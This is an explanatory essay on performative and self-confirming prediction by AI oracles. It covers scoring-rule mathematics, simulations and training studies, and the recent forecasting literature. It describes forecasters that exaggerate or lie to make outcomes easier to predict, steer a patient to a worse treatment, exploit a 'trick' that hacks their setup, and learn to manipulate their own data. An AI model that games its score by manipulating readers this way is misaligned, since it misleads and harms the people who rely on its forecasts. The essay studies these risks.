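A self-confirming answer could be bad because the value it predicts is extreme, such as a donation of £0, or because an ordinary value comes about by terrible means. The donor argument covers only extreme values, and it shows only that the answer can be far from the baseline, which may or may not be bad. A gift of £2,000,000 is as far from the original cheque as a gift of nothing, but the charity would welcome it.

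A self-confirming prediction can cause serious harm even when the predicted value is ordinary. Suppose the company owner, who usually makes $100,000 a year, asks an oracle for a written report. The report forecasts $100,000 again, but describes the company's prospects so grimly that the owner burns down a warehouse for the insurance money. The payout brings the year's profit to exactly $100,000. The forecast is accurate and matches the baseline, so by the formula it is as close as possible. But the formula compares only profits, so it would give the same result if someone had died in the fire.

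Rubi and Johannes worry about this kind of harm on a much larger scale. They point out that life is fairly chaotic, so the easiest worlds to predict may be ones in which everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. The forecasts might still look unremarkable. An oracle asked about the weather, for instance, could predict a normal temperature for a day by which everyone had died.

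In a more familiar case, a doctor withholds treatment because a model gives a patient little chance of survival. If the patient dies, the model looks accurate. Its forecast may have been typical for patients with that illness, but treatment might still have saved this one. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026) note in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* that a correct forecast can be harmful if it leads to a bad action.

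*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a paper on performative prediction, proves that the only stable prediction can be the worst one available, by an arbitrarily large margin. This sounds like Armstrong's result, but "worst" here refers to the predictor's own loss, the penalty by which its developers grade it, not to human welfare. A stable prediction is the best response to the outcomes it produces, but a different prediction might produce outcomes that are easier to predict.

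### Whether real readers react like this

Armstrong concedes that the donor is implausible. Few people would give £1,000,000 if they heard no prediction, but £1 less than any prediction they did hear. Large donations usually follow a longer process involving several people and a definite purpose, and nobody can give more than they have. He thinks real self-fulfilling predictions, notably in politics, mostly occur when the outcome was already finely balanced and the forecast has a small influence. He therefore expects most self-confirming answers to be fairly close to the baseline in practice.

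This seems right for donations, but it may understate the risk when a small change can flip the outcome, as in a close election. If a forecast moves a candidate from 49.8% of the vote to 50.2%, the self-confirming answer is close to the baseline when measured by vote share, but not when measured by who takes office.

Armstrong also makes an exception for predictions that suggest a new plan. An oracle that names the most undervalued share on an exchange in effect tells its readers what to buy. The forecast of ten million dollars similarly led the owner to look for a project that could earn that much. People expect the world with a forecast to resemble the world without it because they assume the forecast won't change behaviour much, but a new plan can change behaviour completely.

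A very capable AI could be powerful partly because it might find strategies nobody had considered. A pure predictor can't carry them out itself, but its readers can. Armstrong thinks the danger depends on whether the predictor could find these exotic answers and how accurate they are compared with mundane ones.

He is unsure about their accuracy, and the donor example shows why intuition may be a poor guide. If every ordinary answer misses by £1 and a bizarre one is exact, an oracle judged only on accuracy should give the bizarre one. Armstrong suggests that a forecast in almost any field could be exact if it led people to build a superpowered AI that then made it true. But a £1 advantage would be hard to detect among ordinary forecasting errors, so it would mainly affect an oracle that could work out the effects of its answers, and have much less effect on one that had to learn them from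 its score.

A commenter doubted that a simple predictor could find such answers, because it learns from a record of past events that contains no examples of them. Armstrong agreed that this is a real barrier for many designs. A system without a good model of the world might never discover that exotic answers exist, and one that has always given standard stock forecasts is unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one. But he replied that it might still reach such an answer gradually, since even ordinary forecasts change people's behaviour a little.

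## Does scoring for accuracy reward answers that change the outcome?

The perverse donor's charity needed a prediction that was exactly right, and the only one was £0. But developers who train an oracle usually can't check whether p = f(p), because they don't know f. They would instead wait to see what happens and grade the forecast with a scoring rule. The forecast with the best expected score usually isn't self-confirming.

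Suppose an oracle knows the reaction function and always gives the answer with the best expected score. Whether training would produce such an oracle is a separate question.

### A false forecast with a better score

A theatre asks an oracle how likely its new show is to sell out, and publishes the answer. People book sooner if they expect the tickets to go, so the chance of selling out depends on the forecast:

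f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The only self-confirming answer is 0.6. The developers use the Brier score, so after a forecast of 0.6 the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 if the show sells out and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

Now suppose the oracle announces that the show is certain to sell out, which raises the chance of a sellout to 0.8. The penalty is 0 if the show sells out and 1 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.20. The forecast is false, because there is still a 0.2 chance that the show won't sell out, but it has a lower expected penalty than the true forecast.

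Boeken and colleagues split the expected penalty into two parts, which explain this result:

expected penalty = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when the chance is one half and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to.

| Oracle announces | Chance of selling out | Penalty from inaccuracy | Penalty from unpredictability | Total |
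|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.2100 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.20 |

Because forecasts affect bookings, the oracle can improve its score by making the event easier to predict, as well as by being accurate. Announcing 1 instead of 0.6 increases inaccuracy by 0.04 but reduces unpredictability by 0.08. If forecasts had no effect on bookings, the unpredictability would be the same whatever the oracle announced, and the oracle could improve its score only by being accurate.

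Unless its forecast is exactly 0.5, the oracle has a stake in the result, because its penalty depends on whether the show sells out. With a forecast of 0.6, the penalty is 0.20 lower if the show sells out than if it doesn't. Raising the forecast slightly makes a sell-out more likely and at first barely reduces accuracy, because the square of a small error is tiny.

How much the oracle exaggerates depends on how much its forecast affects people. In the next table, the self-confirming answer stays at 0.6 and only the slope of f changes.

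| Slope of f | Best-scoring forecast | Chance that follows | Penalty saved compared with 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.0007 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

When the theatre's audience gives the forecast little attention, the oracle gains very little by exaggerating, and the gain would be hard to notice among ordinary forecasting errors. But the gain grows much faster than the influence does. Raising the slope from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the gain about sixty times larger.

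If readers do the opposite of what they expect others to do, the best-scoring forecast errs in the other direction. With f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the self-confirming answer is again 0.6, but the oracle scores best by understating the chance as 0.575, which raises the true chance to about 0.61. This improves its expected score by only about 0.001, much less than when readers follow the forecast.

### The founder and the bank

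Of the founder's three self-confirming answers, 0.8 does worst under the Brier score. Its expected penalty is 0.16, while 0.1 and 0.9 tie at 0.09.

If the oracle announces that the startup is certain to fail, the chance of success falls to 0.05. If it announces certain success, the chance rises to 0.95. Both forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.05, which is lower than for any other forecast. An oracle optimized only for its score would therefore have no basis for choosing between them, even though one nearly guarantees the company's failure and the other nearly guarantees its success.

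In other cases the harmful forecast scores better than any harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, which readers consider when deciding whether to withdraw their money. In their example, announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would make that the actual chance. Under the Brier score, the AI does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95% likely and gives an expected penalty of 0.054. The lowest expected penalty for a reassuring forecast is about 0.078, because some depositors withdraw their money whatever the newspaper prints. If the AI had announced a 10% chance, the forecast would have been accurate and the bank would probably have survived.

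### How general the problem is

The logarithmic score would reduce the theatre oracle's exaggeration but not eliminate it. This score, which developers use to train large language models, grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The penalty for calling something certain and being wrong is infinite, so the oracle would no longer announce 1. It would announce about 0.82, and the true chance would be about 0.71. The self-confirming answer of 0.6 still wouldn't score best.

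Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. ("Strictly" means that no other answer ties with the truth.) For any such rule and any self-confirming answer short of certainty, they construct a reaction function for which that answer is the only accurate one but another answer scores better.

The proof starts from readers who make every forecast come true, so that f(p) = p. Under any strictly proper rule, some of these true forecasts score better than others, because the expected score of a true forecast depends on the probability it reports. The next step is to choose a lower-scoring forecast and weaken the readers' response very slightly, so that only that forecast still comes true exactly. A forecast that scored clearly better before is now slightly false, but it still scores better if the change is small enough.

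This could still be a rare case, but it isn't. For the Brier score, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero shows that the best forecast, if it is not 0 or 1, must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of f at p. The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if the forecast is exactly one half, or if changing it slightly would have no effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth scoring rules in general. If nature draws a smooth reaction function at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that a best-scoring forecast short of certainty is also self-confirming is zero.

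The same equation limits the error. Every forecast is within ½ of ½, so if the slope is never more than L, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most L/2. If L is below 1, that forecast is also at most L/(2(1 − L)) from the self-confirming answer. For the theatre, where L = 0.5, these limits are 0.25 and 0.5. The forecast is actually wrong by 0.2 and is 0.4 from the self-confirming answer. Under the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22L, which is less than half the L/2 limit.

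For yes-or-no questions, developers can make the error as small as they like by choosing an unusual scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose penalty for a small mistake grows exponentially with the forecast. One such rule would lead the theatre's oracle to announce 0.62 when the true chance is 0.61. But to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point at this level of influence, the penalty for a small mistake must be about 4,000 times as large when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. A system trained this way might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalties must vary enormously under any rule with such a guarantee.

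Even a rule like this doesn't stop the oracle from choosing between self-confirming answers. An exponential rule gives the highest one the best score. The founder would get a forecast she likes, close to 0.9, but the newspaper would also forecast a bank run at close to 0.9. If the developers reversed the rule to favor the lowest answer, it would protect the bank but hurt the founder. To choose the right version, they would need to know which outcome is good, and people often use oracles partly to avoid having to specify that.

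With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When L is small, the remaining error is at least proportional to L. This limit applies to most questions people would want to ask, such as which of several candidates will win or how much profit a company will make.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations to see how large the errors might be. They generated 1,000 random reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes, abandoned 52 that took more than two minutes to solve, and found the answer with the best Brier score for each of the rest. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. On average, the forecasts were 0.152 away from the self-confirming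 answer.

These errors are sizeable, but the reaction functions came from a random number generator, not from data on real readers. The average L was about 0.56, so forecasts strongly influenced what happened. The error was more closely correlated with how lopsided the self-confirming answer was (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

### A prophecy that overshoots

Mathematically, an oracle that picks its answer for the best score would typically exaggerate. Its forecast would push events in the direction it names, but not far enough to make the forecast true. People usually describe the danger as an oracle that makes self-fulfilling prophecies. Rubi and Johannes do too, but they add that attempts to make the world more predictable could be dangerous even if they don't end in a self-confirming answer. The mathematical result fits this addition better than the usual description.

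This weakens the safeguard of using an oracle only for questions with a single self-confirming answer that is harmless. That restriction is reassuring only if the oracle is sure to give that answer. The theatre's question has only one self-confirming answer, and the oracle still has a reason to announce something else.

On the other hand, exaggeration is easier to detect than a forecast that comes exactly true. If an oracle gives each of a hundred similar shows a 100% chance of selling out and twenty don't, anyone who keeps a record can see that its forecasts are overconfident. A reviewer who looked only at the average score would miss this, because the score is better than an honest forecaster's.

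One possible repair is to remove the unpredictability from the grade and penalise only the inaccuracy. The developers can't observe the true chance, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate this part from repeated outcomes. If a forecast of p is followed by n independent results, and the event happens in a fraction r of them, the estimate is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation, so the estimate is right on average. Under this grade, the theatre's best answer is 0.6 again, with an expected penalty of zero, while announcing 1 has an expected penalty of 0.04. But the developers need at least two results from the same situation, and the founder might launch her startup only once. All three of her self-confirming answers would also have an expected penalty of zero, so this grade would make the oracle accurate but wouldn't determine which accurate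 answer it gives.

### Steering people to an easier question

An oracle can also improve its score by influencing which question it has to answer. Boeken and colleagues imagine that traffic on Route A is hard to predict. A forecaster might falsely warn of a terrible jam there, so that everyone takes Route B, which is easier to forecast. With Route A empty, nobody finds out that the warning was false.

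They give numbers for a similar case, adapted from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a patient chooses between two treatments by asking an oracle how likely each is to work. Treatment A works half the time and treatment B a quarter of the time. If the oracle answers honestly, the patient chooses A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it says that A works only 20% of the time but tells the truth about B, the patient chooses B. This halves the patient's chance of recovery, but the oracle's expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The lie about A doesn't affect the score because the patient never tries A.

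One way to try to stop a forecast from affecting its own outcome is to ask the oracle what would happen under each treatment. Its answers don't change how often each treatment works, but they still affect which one the patient takes. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest answers to such questions if there are no limits on how forecasts influence the choice.

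In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) tested this with small neural networks. A model forecast the results of eight actions, and a simulated user then chose one. The training took into account how the forecasts changed the user's choice. The models became more accurate about whichever action the user took, because they steered the user toward actions with predictable results. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving.

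Hudson explains that the problem is self-reinforcing. A model that is badly wrong about an action would score poorly if the user took that action, so training pushes the model to steer the user away from it. The model then gets little feedback that would correct the mistake. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit such an incentive when developers build the model's effect on the user into training, as Hudson did deliberately.

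Companies that predict their customers' behaviour may be similarly tempted. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, point out that an internet platform can appear to predict better by pushing its users toward the predicted behaviour, which may harm the users and may not be what the predictions' buyers want. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give the example of a video platform that rewards creators for making consistent videos because the popularity of such videos is easier to predict. They prove that a firm can't gain much by steering people if it has little power to change their behaviour. The second theatre table shows the same pattern on a small scale.

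### Armstrong's four oracles

In 2019 Armstrong simulated four oracles that differ in how they account for their own influence. Each turn, the oracle announces a number x from −5 to 5, and the simulation then draws a random outcome. Both the average outcome, f(x), and the spread around it depend on x. The oracle's penalty is the squared difference between x and the outcome.

There are two self-confirming answers, −2 and 4. Repeated correction moves nearby answers away from −2, where the slope of f is 2, but back to 4. The standard deviation of outcomes is 4 when the answer is 4, 1 when it is −2, and zero when it is below −2.5.

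Armstrong also included a tiny region around 2.5 where the oracle's answer tricks the reader or hacks the setup, reducing the penalty to zero. Outside that region, the answer with the lowest expected penalty is −2.5, at 0.25. It isn't self-confirming, since the average outcome after it is −3, but that outcome is so predictable that the answer has a lower expected penalty than either self-confirming one.

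The first oracle doesn't account for the effect of its answers. It starts with a random number and then announces the average of all outcomes so far. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. It settled at 4 in 69.3% of the runs. In the rest, it fell to −5, the lowest answer allowed, and stayed there while the outcomes averaged −8. About 70% of the possible starting numbers are above −2, so the starting number probably determined where most runs settled. The oracle did worse after it had settled than while it was still learning.

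The second oracle can give only the eleven whole numbers from −5 to 5. It tries them in rotation for 1,000 turns, then spends the other 9,000 repeating the one with the lowest average penalty. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in the rest. The two answers have the same expected penalty. The outcome after −2 varies but averages −2, while the outcome after −3 is always −4.

The third oracle works the same way but can choose from 101 numbers, spaced 0.1 apart. It finds −2.5 and also the trick at 2.5, which it then uses on every remaining turn.

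The fourth is a counterfactual oracle, scored only when nobody reads its answer. On one turn in ten, the simulation hides the announcement and produces the outcome that would have followed an announcement of 0. That outcome averages 1. The oracle learns only from those turns, so it settles at 1. The trick works only on someone who reads the answer, so it can't improve this oracle's score.

| Oracle | Announcement it settled on | Average outcome when people read it | Expected penalty when people read it |
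|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 4 (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 16 |
| | −5 (30.7%) | −8 | 9 |
| 11 possible answers | −2 (50.3%) | −2 | 1 |
| | −3 (49.7%) | −4 | 1 |
| 101 possible answers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Scored on hidden answers | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The developers don't grade the fourth oracle (last row) on the turns when people read its answer, and on those turns its answer is too low by 1 on average. It correctly predicts what would have happened if nobody had read the answer, so it would mislead a reader who took it as a forecast of what will happen now that people have read it.

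The first oracle had the worst penalties, but in most runs it ended at a self-confirming answer because it adjusted its forecast to match the outcomes. It never compared answers by their effects. Two oracles did, and the one with more choices stopped forecasting honestly altogether.

Armstrong designed the simulation to illustrate these behaviours, so it can't show how likely they are. He chose the reaction curve himself, and if it had been steeper around 4, the first oracle would have behaved chaotically instead of settling there. He also assumed that a perfect trick exists and chose where to put it. The second oracle avoids it only because 2.5 isn't a whole number. An oracle with five possible answers, −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5, would have found it. A short list of answers is less likely to include a trick, but somebody still has to check the list.

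The simulation also makes self-fulfilling answers easy to find. The third oracle tries every possible answer about ten times on readers who respond the same way each time, so it is sure to find any answer that receives no penalty. A real oracle that writes in sentences could never try every answer, so it would have to find a self-fulfilling one by chance or work out in advance how people would react.

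## How could a trained predictor come to give such an answer?

Armstrong's third oracle could find its manipulative answer by trying every answer. Developers train large predictors differently, mostly by gradient descent. The model makes a guess, and the training program compares it with the right answer, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the guess would have been slightly closer. Nothing in this procedure refers to readers, so it isn't obvious how training would lead a model to a manipulative answer, even if that answer would get the best score.

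People have proposed three ways this could happen. A model might learn from outcomes that its own earlier answers influenced. It might look ahead while composing an answer and pick a word because of what will follow. Or it might be capable enough to work out that people read its answers, even though nothing in its training showed this.

### Learning from outcomes that the answers changed

A forecaster that keeps learning after its release learns partly from its own effects. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a two-step cycle in which developers optimise a model and its release then shifts the data. What the model learns from the shifted data depends on the training method, as the theatre's oracle shows.

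Suppose the theatre publishes a forecast for each of many similar shows, and the developers update the oracle after each one. The penalty is (p − y)². Gradient descent works out how the penalty would have changed if p had been slightly different and y had stayed the same, which gives a slope of 2(p − y). Averaged over many shows, the slope is

2(p − f(p)),

which is zero only when p = f(p). The oracle therefore settles at 0.6, the self-confirming answer. It doesn't move on to the false forecast of 1, although that would score better.

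Trial and error leads somewhere else. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected penalty simplifies to

0.3 − 0.1p,

so every increase in the forecast improves the average score. If the developers try different forecasts on different shows and keep whatever scores best, they'll end up with an oracle that always announces 1. Both methods use the same scoring rule. The difference is that trial and error gives a forecast credit for the change it caused in the outcome, and gradient descent doesn't.

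The theatre example suggests that the gradual slide into manipulation that Armstrong feared could happen under either method, but would be less purposeful under gradient descent. The founder's oracle would drift from 0.4 down to 0.1 without reaching 0.9, which scores equally well. The drift can still be large, as it would be with the perverse donor.

Demski described a case in which the drift looks more like a search. A person often asks a predictor what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and the predictions that work best as suggestions become the most firmly established. The predictor and the person together end up finding a self-confirming answer, even though the training program doesn't search for one.

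Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether different learning methods would exploit their influence over their own data. In the simplest test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected squared error in the current round. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduces the error in the next.

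Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make a bad prediction in order to get an easier next round. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make the bad prediction. Gradient descent still made that prediction less likely every time, but a copy that happened to make it had an easier next round, did well in the comparison, and so was copied. The models learned the behavior more often when comparisons were more frequent.

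Krueger and colleagues' second test is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and earns it a full point on the next turn. They set the learner to consider only the current turn, so it should never cooperate. Population-based training produced cooperation anyway, even when it compared copies of the learner after every turn and so never measured a delayed benefit. They think this happened because a copy that cooperates now usually also cooperated on the previous turn, and is receiving the reward for that.

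Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes made the same mistake without any population of copies. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. So setting a learner to ignore the future doesn't guarantee that its behavior will ignore the future.

The researchers also built a toy news site where the articles shown change readers' interests and affect which readers come back. They ran it 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate sooner and changed readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate, perhaps because weaker models couldn't exploit the effect. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's effect on its environment benefited another learner, mostly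 solved the problem in the two simple tests but not on the news site.

These systems are tiny, and the researchers deliberately built the incentive into them. The result is still relevant to forecasting, because developers and customers also compare models and keep the ones with the best record. Hudson lists population-based training and economic competition among the ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes without anyone training it to do so. If several companies made forecasts for separate groups of customers, the most successful might be the one whose forecasts made its own customers most predictable. That advantage would be much smaller if they all forecast the same election, because a forecast that made the result more predictable would also help the company's rivals.

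### Choosing a word for what will follow

Most language models first learn from existing text, which their predictions cannot change. Byrnes argued in 2019 that a model trained this way might still choose words for their effects once people used it in a setting where its words had effects.

His argument starts from the fact that good guessing requires looking ahead. Someone choosing between "a" and "an" to follow "I bought" has to anticipate the word after that. A television viewer who realises that a commercial break is starting can predict the next frame better, and has also in effect predicted the next few minutes. Even if training grades only the next word, it rewards a model for predicting what comes later.

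In Byrnes's solar-cell example, the system knows that naming pyrite will bring it strange articles and naming hematite will bring it clear ones. Suppose the system thinks pyrite has a 60% chance of being the right word and hematite 40%. Suppose also that the most likely pyrite article has a one-in-a-million chance of being the one that follows, and the most likely hematite article one in ten thousand. If the system compares whole continuations, pyrite followed by its most likely article has a probability of 0.6 in a million, and hematite followed by its most likely article has a probability of 40 in a million. Hematite then scores higher, even though the system thinks pyrite is more likely to be the right word.

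| Answer | Chance of the answer | Chance of its likeliest article | Chance of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrite | 0.6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000006 |
| Hematite | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |

The hematite continuation is about 67 times as likely, so the system answers "hematite" even though it considers pyrite the better answer.

A commenter called interstice pointed out the error in this reasoning. Once the system has output "pyrite", some article about pyrite is certain to follow. Each possible article is unlikely, but given that answer their chances add up to one, so the chance of "pyrite" is still 0.6. A system that picks its answer at random according to these probabilities would give "pyrite" 60% of the time, however strange the articles were. Interstice added that it isn't hard to build a system with consistent probabilities, since networks that predict each word from the words before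 it already have them.

Byrnes still thought that a system might make this mistake. When a system finds that a likely answer leads to an unlikely article, it can raise its estimate for the article, which is correct, or lower its estimate for the answer, which isn't. People make this mistake all the time, as when they reject a sound premise because its conclusion seems bizarre. Byrnes expected a system to choose correctly more often than chance, but saw no way to guarantee that it always would.

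The error could also come from the way developers use a finished model. Beam search, a method of producing text, keeps several partial continuations and drops those that look unlikely as a whole. It can therefore reject a good answer because of what would come after it, even if the model's probabilities are consistent.

Interstice separately objected that training would discourage the plea from the system trapped in a GPU, even if the plea would raise the system's total accuracy. Suppose the system writes the plea where the real text has the word "corn". Gradient descent makes "corn" more likely at that point and the plea less likely. The easily predicted zeros that come later don't change this, because gradient descent corrects each word against the real text.

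This is a strong objection to the idea that a system could learn the plea by practising it. Byrnes replied that he meant a different process, in which training rewards general habits that help with ordinary guesses, such as looking for patterns everywhere, working out what causes what, and finding a context that makes sense of a long stretch of text. A system that applied these habits to its own situation might produce the plea without ever having benefited from one. Gradient descent can't correct that mistake before the system makes it.

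Another participant in the discussion still doubted that training would encourage strategic behaviour. A system that learns only to predict the next word from the previous ones gains no information by looking ahead, though one that fills blanks in the middle of a text might. By 2021 Byrnes had also become less worried. He now saw the problem as one more reasoning error, which would probably appear early in training and fade as the system learned to check its own thinking.

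Interstice's objection depends on the training program correcting each word separately. Developers now usually follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning, which often gives one reward for a whole answer and so encourages or discourages all its words together. That could encourage an opening that was bad in itself if it led to an easy ending.

### Working out that somebody is reading

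A capable system might not need experience to discover its influence. It could learn from its training text how people use AI systems and conclude that people are probably reading its output. Byrnes thought this would be much harder to prevent than learning from experience. Hudson describes a version where developers train a model entirely on historical data, then release it into a setting where it knows it can influence the outcome.

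Knowing this doesn't determine what the model will do. Suppose it learned one of two rules: give an honest estimate, or give whichever answer will score best. When events have already settled a question, the honest estimate scores best, so training on such questions rewards both rules equally. After release, the theatre's oracle would announce 0.6 under the first rule, if it allowed for the effect of its own publication, and 1 under the second.

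John Maxwell argued in 2019 that a predictor would probably not account for its own influence at all. He contrasted it with a stock analyst who believes a company's shares are overvalued and will stay that way for a month. Before publishing this, the analyst realises that readers will sell and the shares will stop being overvalued, so he looks for a forecast that will still be true after people read it. In Maxwell's view, this check is an extra step that a program doesn't need in order to turn data into a forecast. The forecast can't be part of that data because it doesn't exist yet.

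Maxwell called such a predictor a "dualist". Its picture of the world might include a machine that makes predictions, but the predictor would treat that machine like any other object. A dualist asked about the startup might announce the baseline of 0.4 and be wrong, but it wouldn't be steering anyone on purpose.

One commenter thought training would favour a predictor that models itself by reusing the machinery that already produces its predictions, because this would be simpler than storing a second description of that machinery. Maxwell replied that the training data usually contain nothing about the model, so nothing would lead it to build such a description. This reply seems weaker now that so much text on the web is about language models and was written by them.

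Another commenter asked what would happen if developers had the predictor make real forecasts and rewarded it when they came true. Versions that took account of their own influence would then do better, and training would select them. Maxwell agreed, but said this setup was closer to reinforcement learning and that he had been defending ordinary training on fixed data.

Vanessa Kosoy responded to Maxwell with a simple model of a predictor that drifts toward a self-fulfilling answer even though it assumes that its answers have no effect. The predictor announces one outcome, chosen at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Kosoy considers this the sensible way to predict something long, such as the next US president's inauguration speech. There are too many possible speeches to list with their probabilities, and the most likely one may not resemble a typical speech.

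In the model there are only two outcomes. If the predictor announces A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it announces B, then B always happens. The predictor believes that A has some fixed chance, estimates that chance from past outcomes, and announces A that often. But if it announces A with frequency q, then A happens with frequency

0.99q,

which is always a little less than q. Its estimate keeps falling, and the only value at which it can settle is zero. In the end it always announces B, because announcing B is slightly more reliable at making itself true.

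The model doesn't specify how long this takes, which depends heavily on how the predictor weights past rounds. If it weights them all equally, q after n rounds is roughly proportional to n to the power −0.01. Halving q then takes 2 to the power 100, or about 10³⁰, times as many rounds, which will never happen. But if the developers retrain the predictor from scratch on each large new batch of outcomes, q falls by 1% per batch and halves after about 69 batches. So small differences between self-fulfilling answers matter mainly for systems that developers keep retraining on recent data.

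In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell later described other ways a predictor without self-awareness could arrive at a self-confirming answer. One is to assume that some other forecaster is always right. Suppose a system predicts the founder's future by writing a story about it and revising the story until it is plausible. In the story, she consults a famous oracle. If the oracle tells her 0.4, it turns out to be wrong, so the system rates that version as implausible. The oracle is right only if it says 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so the system's own forecast is likely to be one of these.

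A predictor might also simulate itself, with the simulated copy simulating another copy, and so on until one runs out of computing power and gives no answer. The copy just above it predicts what happens without an answer, which for the startup is 0.4. Each higher copy predicts what would happen if the copy below it gave its answer. Each layer therefore corrects the prediction once, so a deep enough stack ends up very close to 0.1, even though nobody programmed the predictor to look for a self-confirming answer.

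Operators could produce the same sequence by asking the same question repeatedly, if the system took its previous answer into account each time. People would then at least see the number changing and could ask why.

Maxwell came to doubt that belief in a perfect forecaster would always have this effect. A revision that makes the oracle's forecast match events might make the rest of the story less plausible, so the system could stop revising before it reaches a consistent version. Still, none of these three processes requires the system to aim for a high score. They lead toward accurate answers, whether good or bad, but don't push the system to exaggerate as the theatre's oracle does or to choose the most harmful answer available.

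### Which of these could happen now

Developers have trained most forecasting models on questions whose answers were already known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, along with news articles published before each forecast date. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, likewise hide later information from the model, then reward its forecasts by applying a proper scoring rule to the actual outcomes.

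In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. The model searches the web for evidence, and filters remove anything published after the question's cutoff. It slightly outscored every frontier model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost.

A model trained to predict the results of elections that are already over can't change those results, so it can't learn from its own influence during training. It could still make bad forecasts or reason about its readers after release, but training would not have rewarded it for affecting them.

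Other groups avoid grading on final outcomes because a good forecast can easily turn out wrong by chance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning when the target is the price in a busy prediction market. A forecast can't change past prices any more than it can change past outcomes. But if someone used live prices as the target and published the forecasts, traders could move the price toward a forecast within minutes. A forecast might well move the price of a bet on the temperature in Dallas, even though it can't change the temperature itself.

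Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, train a forecaster without using the outcomes of the events it predicts. A second AI model grades the forecaster's searches, evidence and reasoning against a list of criteria. On 126 Polymarket questions, their best model had a Brier score of 0.147 (lower is better). The best of the larger models they tested scored 0.153, and the market itself scored 0.134. This forecaster can't improve its grade by making an event happen. It might improve it by writing reasoning that impresses the grader, but it would then be learning to influence another model, not a human reader.

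The clearest case of training on live outcomes is *FutureWorld* by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Every evening their system collects questions that should resolve the next day, and the model searches the web and gives each event a probability. A day later the system looks up the results, computes the Brier penalty and updates the model. The team trained three open models this way for eight days, with 500 questions a day, and the models' accuracy and Brier scores generally improved. The system discarded about a third of the questions because their results weren't available the next evening.

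This is the full loop of forecast, outcome and update that would let a model learn from its own influence, but the forecasts don't seem to influence the outcomes. The system stores the forecasts until the results come in, and many questions concern things like the weather or the price of pigs. The loop would become riskier if the developers published the forecasts and people acted on them.

Even then, one detail of the training method, known as GRPO, would help. The model answers each question four times, and GRPO reinforces the answers that scored better than the others. All four are scored against the same outcome. Suppose, for example, that the theatre's oracle produces two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.7, and the theatre tosses a coin to decide which to publish.

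| Forecast | Expected penalty if each forecast has its own show and audience | Expected penalty if one show grades both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| 0.7 | 0.230 | 0.240 |

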